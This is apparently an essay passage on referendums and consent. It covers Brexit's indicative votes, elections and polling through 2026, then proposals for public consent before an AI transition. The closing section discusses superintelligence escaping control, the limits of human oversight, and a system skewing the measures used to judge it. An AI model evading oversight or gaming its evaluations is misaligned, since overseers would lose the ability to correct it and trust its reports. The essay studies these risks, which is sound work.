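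MPs did this through indicative votes, which show what a parliament would support but do not bind the government. The Speaker selected eight motions for 27 March. MPs marked a ballot paper for or against each motion instead of walking through the lobbies. They could support as many as they liked and ignore the rest. On 1 April they used the same method to vote on four motions. Three were much the same as before, and the one on revocation was reworded. The table gives the results the Speaker announced, taken from the Hansard texts in Parallel Parliament's *EU* (2019) and its record of 1 April.

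| Option | What it meant | 27 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Leave on 12 April without an agreement | 160–400 | |
| Common market 2.0 | Stay in the single market, with a customs arrangement | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| EFTA and EEA | Stay in the single market, with no customs union | 65–377 | |
| Customs union | Add a permanent customs union to any deal | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Labour's plan | A customs union and close alignment with the single market | 237–307 | |
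| Revocation | Cancel Brexit if the only alternative is no deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |
| Confirmatory vote | Ratify no deal until the public has approved it | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Contingent arrangements | If there is no withdrawal agreement, seek up to two years of tariff-free trade and keep paying the EU | 139–422 | |

The first customs union result may be slightly out, since Hansard's party lists add up to 265 votes for and 271 against.

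MPs disagreed about which option had done best on 27 March. Anna Soubry, who had left the Conservatives, pointed out that the confirmatory vote had received the most support. Angela Eagle, a Labour MP, compared the margins of defeat, which put the customs union ahead. The two options were compatible, because the public could have voted on a deal that included a customs union.

### Why nothing passed

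Julian Lewis, a Conservative who had voted for no deal, observed that night that MPs could vote for or against each of the eight options, rather than having to choose among them, and had rejected them all. He meant this as mockery, but it was also a good explanation of why every option failed.

Suppose that 40 of 100 MPs want a hard Brexit, 30 want a customs union and 30 want another referendum, and that the first and last groups both put the customs union second. The customs union is then the Condorcet winner, because it beats a hard Brexit by 60 to 40 and another referendum by 70 to 30. But if the MPs vote on each option separately and approve only their favourite, a hard Brexit loses by 60 to 40 and the other two options each lose by 70 to 30. The real MPs never ranked the options, so nobody knows whether there was a Condorcet winner.

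Many MPs held out for their first choice. ConservativeHome's *Here we go* (2019) noted that some supporters of common market 2.0 and of a second referendum had voted against each other's proposals, and against a customs union. The name lists in Hansard show that Phillip Lee, Sarah Wollaston and Paul Williams, three of the doctors who had compared Brexit to surgery without proper consent, voted against common market 2.0 on 27 March. They could reasonably argue that MPs should not choose an exit for the public unless the public could then vote on it. But by rejecting the softer exits, they also made a harder one more likely.

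Abstentions also mattered. On 27 March, 34 Scottish National Party MPs voted against no deal, but Parallel Parliament lists no vote from the party on the customs union proposal, which lost by at most eight votes. On 1 April the customs union proposal lost by three votes, and TheyWorkForYou counts 100 MPs as absent. These included the seven Sinn Féin MPs, who do not take their seats, and members of the cabinet, who abstained while other Conservatives had a free vote.

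Each group had reason to hold out as long as it thought the deadlock would help it. Supporters of no deal knew it would happen automatically if nothing else passed. People who wanted a referendum hoped MPs would turn to one in desperation. Ministers hoped MPs would come back to May's deal, and Stephen Barclay, the Brexit secretary, told them after both rounds that they should.

Margaret Beckett, who had proposed the confirmatory vote on 27 March, had expected all the options to fail in the first round. She understood that MPs would first find out which ideas had little support and then try ranking the others. But the second round used the same yes-or-no votes as the first. Common market 2.0 still gained 73 votes in five days, which suggests that some MPs had started to compromise. Nick Boles, its sponsor, thought too few Conservatives had compromised, and he left their parliamentary party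 that evening. On 3 April MPs split 310 to 310 on whether to hold a third round, and the Speaker used his casting vote against it.

The referendum gave MPs no reason to compromise, because the vote to leave did not establish which way of leaving voters preferred. The motion to stay in the single market without a customs union began by recognising Parliament's "democratic duty" to respect the result. Mike Penning, a Conservative who had voted for no deal, said that his constituents had voted to leave "not with caveats". Deidre Brock, of the Scottish National Party, had met people who wanted British laws made at home but also wanted to keep free movement. She told a debate on 1 April that in 2016 "there was no plan to vote for" (Hansard). In 2019, therefore, any MP who wanted to leave could reject every form of exit but their own and still claim to be honouring the vote. If voters had approved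 a plan, an MP who wanted a different exit would have had to explain why it should replace the one they chose.

A clearer mandate might not have been enough, since May had lost her majority in 2017 and many of her own MPs were willing to defy her. A win for the customs union would not have settled much either, because she could have ignored the result and MPs would still have had to pass the legislation.

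### Johnson's deal

Boris Johnson replaced May in July and said that Britain would leave on 31 October with or without a deal. In September Parliament passed a law requiring him to ask the EU for more time unless MPs approved a deal or an exit without one by 19 October. He reached a new agreement with the EU on 17 October.

Johnson's deal kept most of May's text but replaced the backstop. Great Britain would leave the single market and the customs union completely. Northern Ireland would legally belong to the UK's customs territory but apply EU customs rules and many of the single market's rules on goods, so officials would check some goods arriving from Great Britain. Northern Ireland's assembly could later vote to end these arrangements. The new political declaration aimed for a free trade agreement, a more distant relationship with the EU than many MPs had wanted.

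In April, Brock had reminded MPs of a Vote Leave press release in which Johnson, Michael Gove and Priti Patel promised that the Irish border would operate as before. Johnson's deal kept the land border open, but only by putting checks between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom. The Democratic Unionist Party, which had kept the Conservatives in office since 2017, opposed the deal.

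On 19 October MPs passed an amendment by Letwin that withheld approval of the deal until they had passed the bill to carry it out. According to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Votes* (2019), the Democratic Unionists supported the amendment and nearly all the Conservatives voted against it. Three days later, MPs backed the bill by 329 to 299 at second reading, the vote on its general principle, which was the first time the Commons had given any exit deal a majority. Some Labour MPs who voted for the bill wanted to amend it, perhaps by adding a customs union. The same evening, MPs refused by 322 to 308 to rush it through in three days. Johnson could have accepted a slower timetable, but he put the bill aside and asked for an election, which MPs agreed to hold on 12 December.

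### What the election could decide

The Conservatives campaigned on the slogan "Get Brexit Done" and won 365 of the 650 seats, a majority of 80. Supporters of Johnson's deal could argue that this gave the consent to specific terms that the 2016 referendum had not. Voters could now read the withdrawal agreement. The Conservative manifesto said that Britain would leave the single market and the customs union, and Johnson said that every Conservative candidate had promised to vote for the deal. Voters who disliked it could choose Labour, which offered to negotiate a softer deal and hold a referendum between that and staying in the EU, or the Liberal Democrats, who promised to cancel Brexit if they won a majority.

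By January 2020 Britain had held an election, a vote in Parliament and a referendum, the three ways of testing opinion that Alan Renwick had listed in 2016, although it had held the referendum first.

The result looked much less decisive in votes than in seats. The Conservatives won 43.6% of the vote, only 1.2 points more than in 2017, when they lost their majority. They gained seats mainly because Labour's share fell from 40% to 32%, much of the opposition vote was split, and the Brexit Party did not stand in seats the Conservatives already held. Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, the Greens and Plaid Cymru, which were open to another referendum, together won about 51%. Parties that wanted to leave without one won about 47%.

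This does not prove that a majority wanted another referendum, because Labour had tried to keep its Leave supporters and some of its voters probably preferred Johnson's deal to staying in the EU. But after the 2017 election, Bongardt and Torres counted every Labour vote as support for a party that accepted Brexit. Anyone who found that method convincing for 2017 should also accept its result for 2019.

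Adding up party votes is an unreliable way to measure support for either side, because elections combine many issues. People also voted on the health service, on whether Corbyn should be prime minister, and often on which candidate could beat the one they feared most. Some who disliked Johnson's deal will have voted Conservative anyway, to keep Labour out or to end the argument on almost any terms. A referendum between the deal and Remain would have separated Brexit from these other concerns. Polls that autumn mostly gave Remain a narrow lead, so such a vote could have gone either way.

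The election therefore gave Johnson a clear mandate to pass his withdrawal agreement, and a much more specific one than the referendum had given May. It did not amount to the consent of each voter, or even of a majority. It also could not cover the full final outcome, because the trade agreement did not yet exist. The manifesto narrowed the possibilities to a free trade agreement or, if the talks failed, no trade agreement. But the slogan "Get Brexit Done" suggested that the work was nearly finished, although trade negotiations had not begun.

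The new Commons approved the withdrawal bill by 330 to 231 on 9 January 2020, and Britain left the EU on 31 January. The October version of the bill would have required ministers to get MPs' approval for their aims in the trade negotiations and for the resulting treaty, but Johnson removed that clause after the election.

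## 2020 to 2026: the vote judged by what followed

Leave voters learned what leaving meant on 24 December 2020, four and a half years after the referendum, when Boris Johnson's government and the EU agreed the Trade and Cooperation Agreement. The treaty kept most goods free of tariffs but left Britain outside the single market and the customs union. It was close to the Canada model that ministers had described before the referendum. MPs passed the law to implement it in a single day, by 521 votes to 73, and the treaty took effect as the year ended.

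People could now judge the referendum by its results. Voters who knowingly took a risk had accepted that the result might be bad, so it matters how much of the actual result anyone had predicted in 2016.

### Which forecasts held

The best-known forecast, published by the Treasury in May 2016, was wrong. The Treasury predicted that a vote to leave would cause a year-long recession, and that within two years output would be at least 3.6% lower than if Britain stayed, with about half a million more people out of work. The pound fell sharply and prices rose as a result, but the economy kept growing, and by 2018 unemployment had dropped to about 4%, its lowest since the 1970s. The Treasury had not allowed for any response from the Bank of England, which cut interest rates in August 2016. Leave campaigners had called the forecast scaremongering, and within months they seemed to be right, which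 gave their supporters some reason to doubt the long-term warnings too.

Those warnings have proved more accurate. The average forecast during the campaign was that leaving would make the economy 4% smaller in the longer term, according to Al Majalla's *Brexit has deepened the UK economy’s flaws and dulled its strengths*. The Treasury had forecast that output after 15 years would be 3.8% lower under the Norway model, 6.2% lower with a deal like Canada's, and 7.5% lower on World Trade Organization rules. So a good part of the apparent uncertainty was about which kind of exit would be chosen, and ministers could have narrowed the options before the vote.

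In November 2025 the US National Bureau of Economic Research published the most pessimistic of the recent estimates. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) estimated that Brexit had reduced output by 6% to 8% by 2025, employment and productivity by 3% to 4% each, and investment by 12% to 18% (12% to 13% in another version of the paper). They found that the 2016 forecasts were accurate for the first five years but too optimistic over ten.

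Bloom and colleagues think the damage built up gradually. They blame lower demand, uncertainty, the time managers spent on Brexit, and a "protracted Brexit process" that left money and workers in the wrong places. If they are right, some of the damage came from the long argument over what leaving meant, as well as from the trade barriers that followed.

Nobody can observe a Britain that stayed in the EU, so every estimate of Brexit's economic effect needs a substitute. One such substitute was a "synthetic" Britain, a weighted mix of countries that together had matched Britain's economy before the referendum. According to the Miami Herald, the United States made up 61% of the mix, Estonia 11%, Greece 10% and Italy 7%. Julian Jessop, an economist at the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, objects that American growth has been exceptional since 2020, and that countries that resembled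 Britain before Brexit may not be a good match afterwards.

If American output were 5% higher for reasons that would never have helped Britain, a mixture that is 61% American would overstate Britain's loss by about three percentage points, so an 8% loss would really be about 5%. But NBER's *Measuring Brexit's Economic Toll on the United Kingdom* notes that Bloom and colleagues also drew on a survey of British firms. That evidence does not depend on how fast America grew. Jessop is more sympathetic to this part of their case. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, he accepts that uncertainty hurt smaller firms and investment, though he thinks the uncertainty has eased and investment has started to recover.

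China Daily (2025) reported that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, puts the loss at 4%. That matches the average forecast of 2016, but it is poor evidence that the forecast was right, because the OBR got its figure in 2020 by averaging other people's forecasts. John Springford's estimate of 5% or 6% lies in between. In The Parliament Magazine's *Ten years after Brexit, British political instability puts brakes on EU-UK “reset”* (2026), he worried that the economy was still growing more slowly than before, so that "the loss may continue to grow".

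These estimates all show a loss but differ on its size. A Leave voter who had taken the average forecast seriously would have accepted roughly the right kind of risk, but expected perhaps half the loss that followed.

Forecasters also expected Britain to trade less with the EU, and they were broadly right about goods. The OBR assumes that imports and exports will both end up about 15% lower than if Britain had stayed. Exports of goods have been weak since 2021, but exports of services such as consulting have grown strongly. The pandemic was disrupting trade everywhere when the new border checks began, so the final effect is hard to measure.

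Most voters had expected leaving the EU to reduce immigration, and they were wrong. Net migration (arrivals minus departures) was a little over 300,000 in the year before the vote. It passed 900,000 in the year to mid-2023, then fell to about 200,000 two years later. Free movement had ended, and more EU citizens were leaving Britain than arriving. But the government issued far more visas to workers and students from the rest of the world and admitted many people from Ukraine and Hong Kong.

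Most of the rise in immigration therefore came from choices British governments made with powers that leaving had given them, rather than from bad luck or directly from leaving. People who voted Leave so that Westminster would decide had agreed to let it make such choices, but those who voted Leave to lower immigration had a fair complaint, at least until the numbers came down.

No forecast in 2016 included the pandemic or the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The campaigns also didn't discuss what a second Donald Trump term would mean for Britain outside the EU. Leave supporters could point out that in 2025 he put a general tariff of 10% on British goods, compared with 15% on the EU's. But Persuasion's *How solid is opinion shift on Brexit and Rejoin?* (2026), published with the left-leaning Institute for Public Policy Research, found that his presidency had also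 made defence a strong reason to want to rejoin.

### Who thinks it was a mistake

By June 2026, 29% of people thought Britain had been right to vote to leave and 58% thought it had been wrong, according to *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (2026) by Peter Kellner, a former president of YouGov. YouGov had never before found fewer than 30% saying the vote was right. Its own *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?* gives nearly identical figures of 30% and 57%.

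The change in opinion extends well beyond the groups that voted Remain. People in "routine" jobs, many of whom had backed Leave, thought leaving was wrong by 46% to 36%. Almost one in three Leave voters had changed their minds or had doubts, though most had not.

Kellner also cites a NatCen study that tracked Leave voters' expectations. In 2017, 57% expected the economy to improve and immigration to fall. By 2024, most Leave voters felt that these hopes had not been fulfilled. More in Common, a research group that studies social division, found that four in ten people thought leaving had made their daily lives worse, four times as many as thought it had made them better.

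Some of the shift in opinion happened without anyone changing their mind, because older voters, who mostly backed Leave, have died and younger people who favour the EU have reached voting age. Persuasion estimates that this turnover accounts for about 40% of the fall in support for being outside the EU in England and Wales since 2016.

Leave won just over 53% of the vote in England and Wales. Polls that exclude undecided people now put support for staying out at about 36%, some 17 points lower, assuming that England and Wales are close to the national figure. Two-fifths of that fall is about 7 points. On this rough calculation, Leave support would have dropped to about 46%, low enough to lose a referendum, even if every surviving voter of 2016 had stuck with their choice.

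The share of people who think David Cameron was right to hold the referendum has also fallen, from 66% just before the vote to 43% ten years later, when 38% said he was wrong, according to King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on*. In the age breakdown from Ipsos (2026), only people aged 55 and over still thought on balance that he had been right. Many respondents were probably judging the decision to hold a vote by how it turned out. The poll question also doesn't separate people who dislike referendums from people who wanted a better one.

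### What regret can show

People can regret something they agreed to, so regret expressed in 2026 polls cannot cancel whatever consent Leave voters gave in 2016. The polls are at most weak evidence of what those voters had understood, because people regret things for different reasons.

Suppose three Leave voters now wish they had voted Remain. The first believed the forecasts but accepted the risk for the sake of self-government. The second was certain that leaving would make the country richer. The third still likes the idea of leaving but thinks ministers handled it badly. Only the second gives much support to the argument that voters did not know what they were agreeing to, but a poll asking whether the vote was right or wrong would count all three the same way. Ipsos asked a more relevant question, and the share who said Brexit was going worse than they had predicted rose from 28% in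 2021 to 48% in 2026. However, those figures include Remain voters, who had mostly predicted that it would go badly.

Regret is more relevant to whether the decision should stay open. Critics of Brexit can say that most people have called it a mistake since 2022, too long for a passing mood, and that nobody under 28 in 2026 had been old enough to vote in the referendum. Voters under 25, who oppose Brexit by ten to one, did not consent to it in any sense and will live with it longest.

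Leave supporters can reply that they waited 41 years for another vote after the 1975 referendum confirmed Britain's membership. Polls around 1980 showed majorities for leaving, but no government held a vote then. EU membership, like every lasting arrangement, also binds people who were too young to choose it. A country that reversed such decisions whenever the polls turned could not make trade deals.

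This is a reasonable argument for patience, but it does not support treating the result as permanent. Membership was open to revision throughout those 41 years. In 1983 Labour promised to take Britain out if it won the general election, and it lost badly. People who want to rejoin can likewise ask to put their case to voters. That would not break the promise ministers made to voters in 2016, because ministers kept it when Britain left.

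### Whether governments wasted the freedom

Dominic Cummings of Vote Leave, who later worked for Johnson in Downing Street, does not accept that events have proved him wrong. In an essay for UnHerd, Cummings (2026) argues that governments refused to use the freedom that leaving gave them. He writes that Vote Leave's plan had begun in 2019 and 2020, but "the Tories stopped it all". He blames Britain's stagnation on its systems for planning, energy, housing and government procurement, and on a civil service that protects itself. He thinks politicians talk about rejoining the EU because they would rather argue about Brexit than fix these problems. He says Britain has benefited from avoiding some recent EU regulations, but he credits inertia for that, not ministers.

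Many people agree with at least part of this argument. Luke Tryl, the director of More in Common, said that young people tend to think Brexit has failed, but that few of them, or of the wider public, think it was doomed from the start. They think it could have worked but that politicians "ruined" it, according to Newswav's *Most Gen Z Britons want vote to rejoin the EU*. The argument also fits the most defensible account of what Leave voters agreed to, which is that they were choosing who should decide. On that account, the people who made the later choices are to blame for them.

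But Cummings is not well placed to make this argument, because in 2015 he advised his side against having a plan for leaving. Voters therefore never approved the programme that he says governments abandoned. They gave the new powers to whoever would be in office, and it was easy to foresee that later ministers might use them badly or not at all.

Better ministers could not have avoided all of the costs either. Cummings says "you can barely even see the single market in the data", but firms faced new customs forms and checks whatever Britain did about planning or procurement. His case is stronger on uncertainty, because if Bloom and colleagues are right that a drawn-out process did much of the damage, a government that had quickly settled on one kind of exit would have done less damage. This is also an argument against holding the referendum before anyone had settled on a kind of exit.

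### Rejoining on unstated terms

Support for rejoining the EU has the same weakness that the Leave majority had. In July 2025 YouGov found that 54% of people supported rejoining and 32% opposed it. Before it left, Britain had opt-outs from the euro and from the Schengen area, within which people cross borders without showing a passport. When YouGov asked people to suppose that the EU would let Britain back only if it joined both, support fell to 36% and opposition rose to 45%. What UK Thinks' *If the only basis on which the EU was willing to allow* (2025) records the question's wording.

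A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked about rejoining the EU on the old terms. What UK Thinks' *Would you support or oppose the UK rejoining the EU* (2025) includes that poll.

| Terms described in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 32% |
| The deal Britain had before it left | 55% | 25% |
| No opt-outs, so joining the euro and Schengen | 36% | 45% |

Support is almost the same in the first two rows. This suggests, as Kellner also suspects, that many people who say they want to rejoin are picturing the membership Britain used to have.

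The EU may not let Britain rejoin with its old opt-outs. In the four largest member states, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, between 51% and 63% of people would welcome Britain back, but only about one in five would let it return on its old terms. When YouGov asked what should happen if Britain would rejoin only with its opt-outs, more people in those countries wanted to keep it out than let it in. Kellner thinks Britain might still keep the pound, since several members have never adopted the euro, but says it could not assume so. Leave campaigners made a similar mistake in 2016 when they described the deal they wanted as though other countries had already agreed to it.

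The terms matter to both sides. Without the opt-outs, support fell from 84% to 59% among Remain voters and from 21% to 10% among Leave voters.

Persuasion surveyed more than 3,000 voters in June 2026 and ran experiments that showed people possible deals, with the obligations each would carry and the attacks it would face. Rejoining led by about 64% to 36% in ordinary polls, but by only 52% to 48% after people had seen the obligations and attacks. Any commitment to the euro, even a theoretical one, reduced support by 7 or 8 points, and hostile coverage of payments to the EU budget reduced it by about 9. Free movement did not reduce support when described neutrally, a big change from 2016. Among Leave voters, the attacks undid any persuasion, so the remaining majority depended on younger voters.

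An experiment of this kind cannot predict the result of a campaign, because both sides would have months to adapt. But Leave might have suffered a similar drop if ministers had tied it to a particular form of exit. A closer economic relationship, such as a customs union, kept more of its support, at 58% to 42%.

People can also support several incompatible futures when pollsters ask about each one separately, as MPs could in the indicative votes. In September 2026, 59% backed rejoining the EU (Barber, 2026, *Majority of the British public backs rejoining the EU, YouGov finds*). In the same month, 73% supported a closer relationship without rejoining the EU, the single market or the customs union (YouGov, 2026), so at least 32% must have supported both. UK in Changing Europe's *Ten Years On* (2026) sets out seven possible futures, from a looser version of the present treaty to full membership.

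### The Burnham government and another referendum

In September 2026, Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister who succeeded Keir Starmer, promised his party's conference that he would set out the options for Britain's long-term relationship with the EU. In interviews afterwards, he mentioned a customs union, the single market and rejoining, and said "we could go all the way" (Self, 2026, *Burnham says rejoining EU among options for Britain*).

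In a YouGov poll for *The Times* soon afterwards, 52% said they would vote to rejoin the EU in a referendum and 27% to stay out, while 15% did not know and 7% would not vote. A referendum before any return was favoured by 64%, including 54% of those who would vote to rejoin and 94% of those who would vote to stay out (Barber, 2026, *Majority of Brits would vote to rejoin the EU in referendum re-run*). After a decade of argument over the first vote, most people evidently still did not want politicians to make such a decision alone.

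In November YouGov ran an experiment on how people would vote on rejoining the EU under different terms. YouGov's *Rejoin referendum* reports that the number who would vote to rejoin changed substantially depending on whether Britain joined the euro and whether it got back its budget rebate. YouGov's *Public opinion on a rejoin referendum* found that the public would accept a vote within five years but was split on whether trying to rejoin was a priority.

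By then Burnham had retreated, as the political analyst Kirsty Hughes describes in *Burnham Goes Cold on Rejoining the EU* (2026). In mid-November he told Welsh Labour's conference that he would respect "the referendum result" and the red lines in the party's manifesto, which ruled out rejoining the EU, the single market or the customs union. Two days later he said that the government would present its assessment of the options "to inform decisions in the next parliament", and that the British people would be "the boss" at every stage. Hughes calls this an abdication, arguing that a prime minister is supposed to lead.

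The appeal to the referendum is also odd. More than ten years after the vote, a Labour prime minister who thinks Brexit has done more harm than good was citing the result to defend limits the ballot paper had not mentioned.

Later that week, Britain and the EU agreed a package on food trade, carbon markets, fishing and youth mobility, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Rules Out Immediate UK Rejoin in Brexit Trade Reset* (2026). Springford had estimated in June that the whole programme of closer ties begun under Starmer would recover about a tenth of what Brexit had cost. On 23 November Burnham said it would be "unthinkable" to rejoin without a referendum (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Says Rejoining EU Without Referendum Would Be ‘Unthinkable’*, 2026).

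It is easier to show voters the terms of joining the EU before they decide than the terms of leaving. A country applies, negotiates an accession treaty and then ratifies it, so it can hold a referendum on the finished treaty. Norway did this in 1972 and 1994, and its voters said no both times. Britain could do the same, hold a vote before applying, or do both.

British politicians again have reasons to put the question to voters early. Persuasion found that support for rejoining fell markedly if negotiations would occupy the government for more than 12 to 18 months, and accession talks might well take longer. King's College London found that promising a second referendum would raise the share of people likely to consider voting Labour from 31% to 45%. No other EU policy it tested made a meaningful difference, so Labour has more to gain from promising a vote than from committing to a particular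 relationship with the EU. Burnham's remark on 23 November leaves unclear whether that vote would come before or after the negotiations.

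## 2023 to 2026: proposals to ask the public before an AI transition

The debate over whether to ask voters before or after the terms of a change are known now extends to artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work people do. They hope to follow it with superintelligence, which would outperform everyone at most of that work. If they succeed, they could bring about an AI transition, a change to a society in which AI systems do most of the important work or make most of the important decisions. A growing number of writers think the public should agree to this transition before it happens, but few have said how.

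### Who wants to ask, and what they would ask

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, helped collect principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public views. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal thought that such exercises avoided the main question. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because a company that invites comments has already chosen which subjects are open to comment.

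Governments had mostly discussed guardrails, rules to limit the harm AI does. Lazar and Pascal also want a "democratic greenlight", a public decision on whether to build AGI at all. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose not to pursue. If the public said yes, Lazar and Pascal would want a publicly funded developer to work alongside the companies. They do not say who would vote, on what question or by what majority.

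They also worry about AGI that works as intended. If it governed better than people do, people would be tempted to let it carry out their decisions, then choose which problems to tackle, and eventually set their priorities. A public that had approved AGI as a tool could stop governing itself without deciding to.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched its Statement on Superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute has since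 counted more than 134,000 signatures.

The Statement does not define buy-in or say who would decide whether the public had given it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that in a poll commissioned by the institute, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported continuing without regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people who did not support unregulated development may have been undecided or wanted a race with rules.

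Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable and added, "We did." The institute had polled only one country. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the 64% as agreement with the whole Statement, but the question Hardin describes covered only the scientific condition.

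Aguirre (2025) had set out a fuller case in March in *Keep the Future Human*, which argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and should encourage narrower tools instead. Humanity might later choose to go further, but this would be a "momentous and irreversible decision" for "humanity as a whole". Aguirre accepts that waiting would delay cures for diseases, which is "a real cost", but argues that people could still build superintelligence later and might be unable to undo it if they rushed. The sample plan in his appendices does not include a public vote. Governments would agree limits on computing power through a new international agency, which could raise the limits if it thought this safe.

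Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African columnist, has called for an actual referendum. His February 2026 piece in Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are deciding the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris also says that leading developers privately put the chance of human extinction at 20% and are willing to take it. Sidley thinks the public has a claim on any system that shapes billions of lives, but he admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

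In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed using popular chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, and people would then debate the draft online. If time allowed, the process would move to local and national citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue before making recommendations, and to referendums where possible. Finally, a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

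Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users do not represent humanity and the models that summarise their views are not neutral. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected these documents without discarding them. This is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect text, as long as people can still correct it later. Her final text would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments face some consequences for ignoring. The plan would therefore give people a say in what AI is for, but no power to stop a company from building it.

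### Whether a majority should decide

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley worries about what majorities might do with such power. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with different values share control of government without being able to crush each other, from "homogenizing" democracy, in which the majority imposes its values on everyone. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on every new building, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. Similarly, if half the public hates a product, a quarter likes it and the rest don't care, a vote could take it away from people who want it.

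One of Masley's readers replied that plenty of people would happily ban fast food and see nothing undemocratic in it. That is probably true, but it does more to explain Masley's worry than to answer it.

Masley's argument applies better to chatbots than to superintelligence. People who dislike chatbots can mostly avoid them, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that escaped control. Masley accepts this difference and thinks citizens have as much right to a say over extreme AI risks as over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons.

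His objection to majority rule also counts against a vote to build superintelligence. If 60% of voters accepted a one-in-five risk of extinction for new medicines, they would impose far more on the other 40% than a town does by refusing a mosque. As in 2016, a majority could give politicians a mandate, but it could not consent for the people it outvoted.

### Whether anyone could give informed consent

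The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the public could not validly agree to superintelligence even if everyone voted for it. He explained why in a September 2025 podcast interview, The Diary Of A CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030*, and the blogger shanzson transcribed the main points in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*. Yampolskiy argued that researchers need consent from the people they experiment on, and that people can consent only to something they comprehend. Because nobody can explain or predict what a superintelligent system would do, he said, "it's impossible to get consent by definition", and building one would always be an unethical experiment.

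Much of the argument depends on the claim that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, for which Yampolskiy offers a short proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). If a person could predict those decisions, that person could make the same ones and so would be just as intelligent. This would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

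The proof at most rules out predicting every decision, which is less than Yampolskiy needs. A novice who can't play like a grandmaster can still predict that one will recapture a queen and win the game. *On Controllability of AI* allows that statistical prediction could still do better than chance, and consent often requires no more than that. Patients agree to take drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown how often those drugs help and harm.

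But drug companies can offer those figures only because other people took the drug first. The first superintelligence would have no such record, and weaker systems might be a poor guide to it. People could therefore give reasonably informed consent to an AI system slightly more capable than the ones they already use, but Yampolskiy's objection would still largely apply to a leap to superintelligence.

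One of shanzson's readers complained that in several arguments Yampolskiy goes from saying superintelligence could kill everyone to saying it would. The argument about consent does not depend on that step. A doctor who secretly gives a patient an untested drug has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be harmless.

Yampolskiy also said that people whose work affects others should ask their permission. Asking could serve a purpose even if nobody can give that permission, because refusing takes less knowledge than consenting. Someone offered an unlabelled pill, for example, can turn it down without knowing what it contains. A vote on superintelligence could therefore produce a valid No even if it could not produce a valid Yes, which fits A. V. Dicey's view of the referendum as a people's veto.

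### Whether the public could take its consent back

People who agree to something open-ended are better protected if they can withdraw, as volunteers can from UK Biobank, but to use that right well they must be able to tell whether things are going badly. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that every system of oversight rests on the unstated assumption that they can, because it presupposes that the people in charge and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds.

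Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, uses central banks as an example of oversight by non-experts. Politicians know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Such checks would all weaken at once if the overseers could not understand a superintelligent system well enough to judge its performance.

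Rost tests this on an imagined superintelligence that has limited powers and tries to do its job. People can legally override it, and the arrangement lapses unless they renew it at regular intervals. The arrangement still fails four of Rost's six tests of good governance. He thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, including the lack of a backup if the system breaks down. The other two would need new political theory, because nobody has worked out how a government could justify its decisions to people who cannot follow the reasons, or how people could effectively contest a power that far outthinks them.

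Rost considers several replies:

- **Better tools might make AI reasoning readable.** This would help if people cannot follow a system only because they cannot see inside it. Courts have had that problem with software that predicts reoffending, whose developer kept its workings secret. It would not help if the reasoning were beyond human minds even when fully displayed.
- **People could judge by results.** The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need to know its record, not its reasoning. Rost finds this the most promising route, but a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people used to judge it.
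- **Several AI systems could check each other.** Rost thinks this might reduce the danger of relying on a single system. Lazar and Pascal reject it as a substitute for control by people.
- **The tests are rigged.** They come from democratic theory, so perhaps a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures reveal what the theory had been taking for granted.

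Rost is writing about AI that governs, which is only one possible result of building superintelligence. But if he is right, a promise of regular votes would be of limited use, because the public could keep voting after it had lost the ability to judge what it was voting about.

### Four lessons from Brexit

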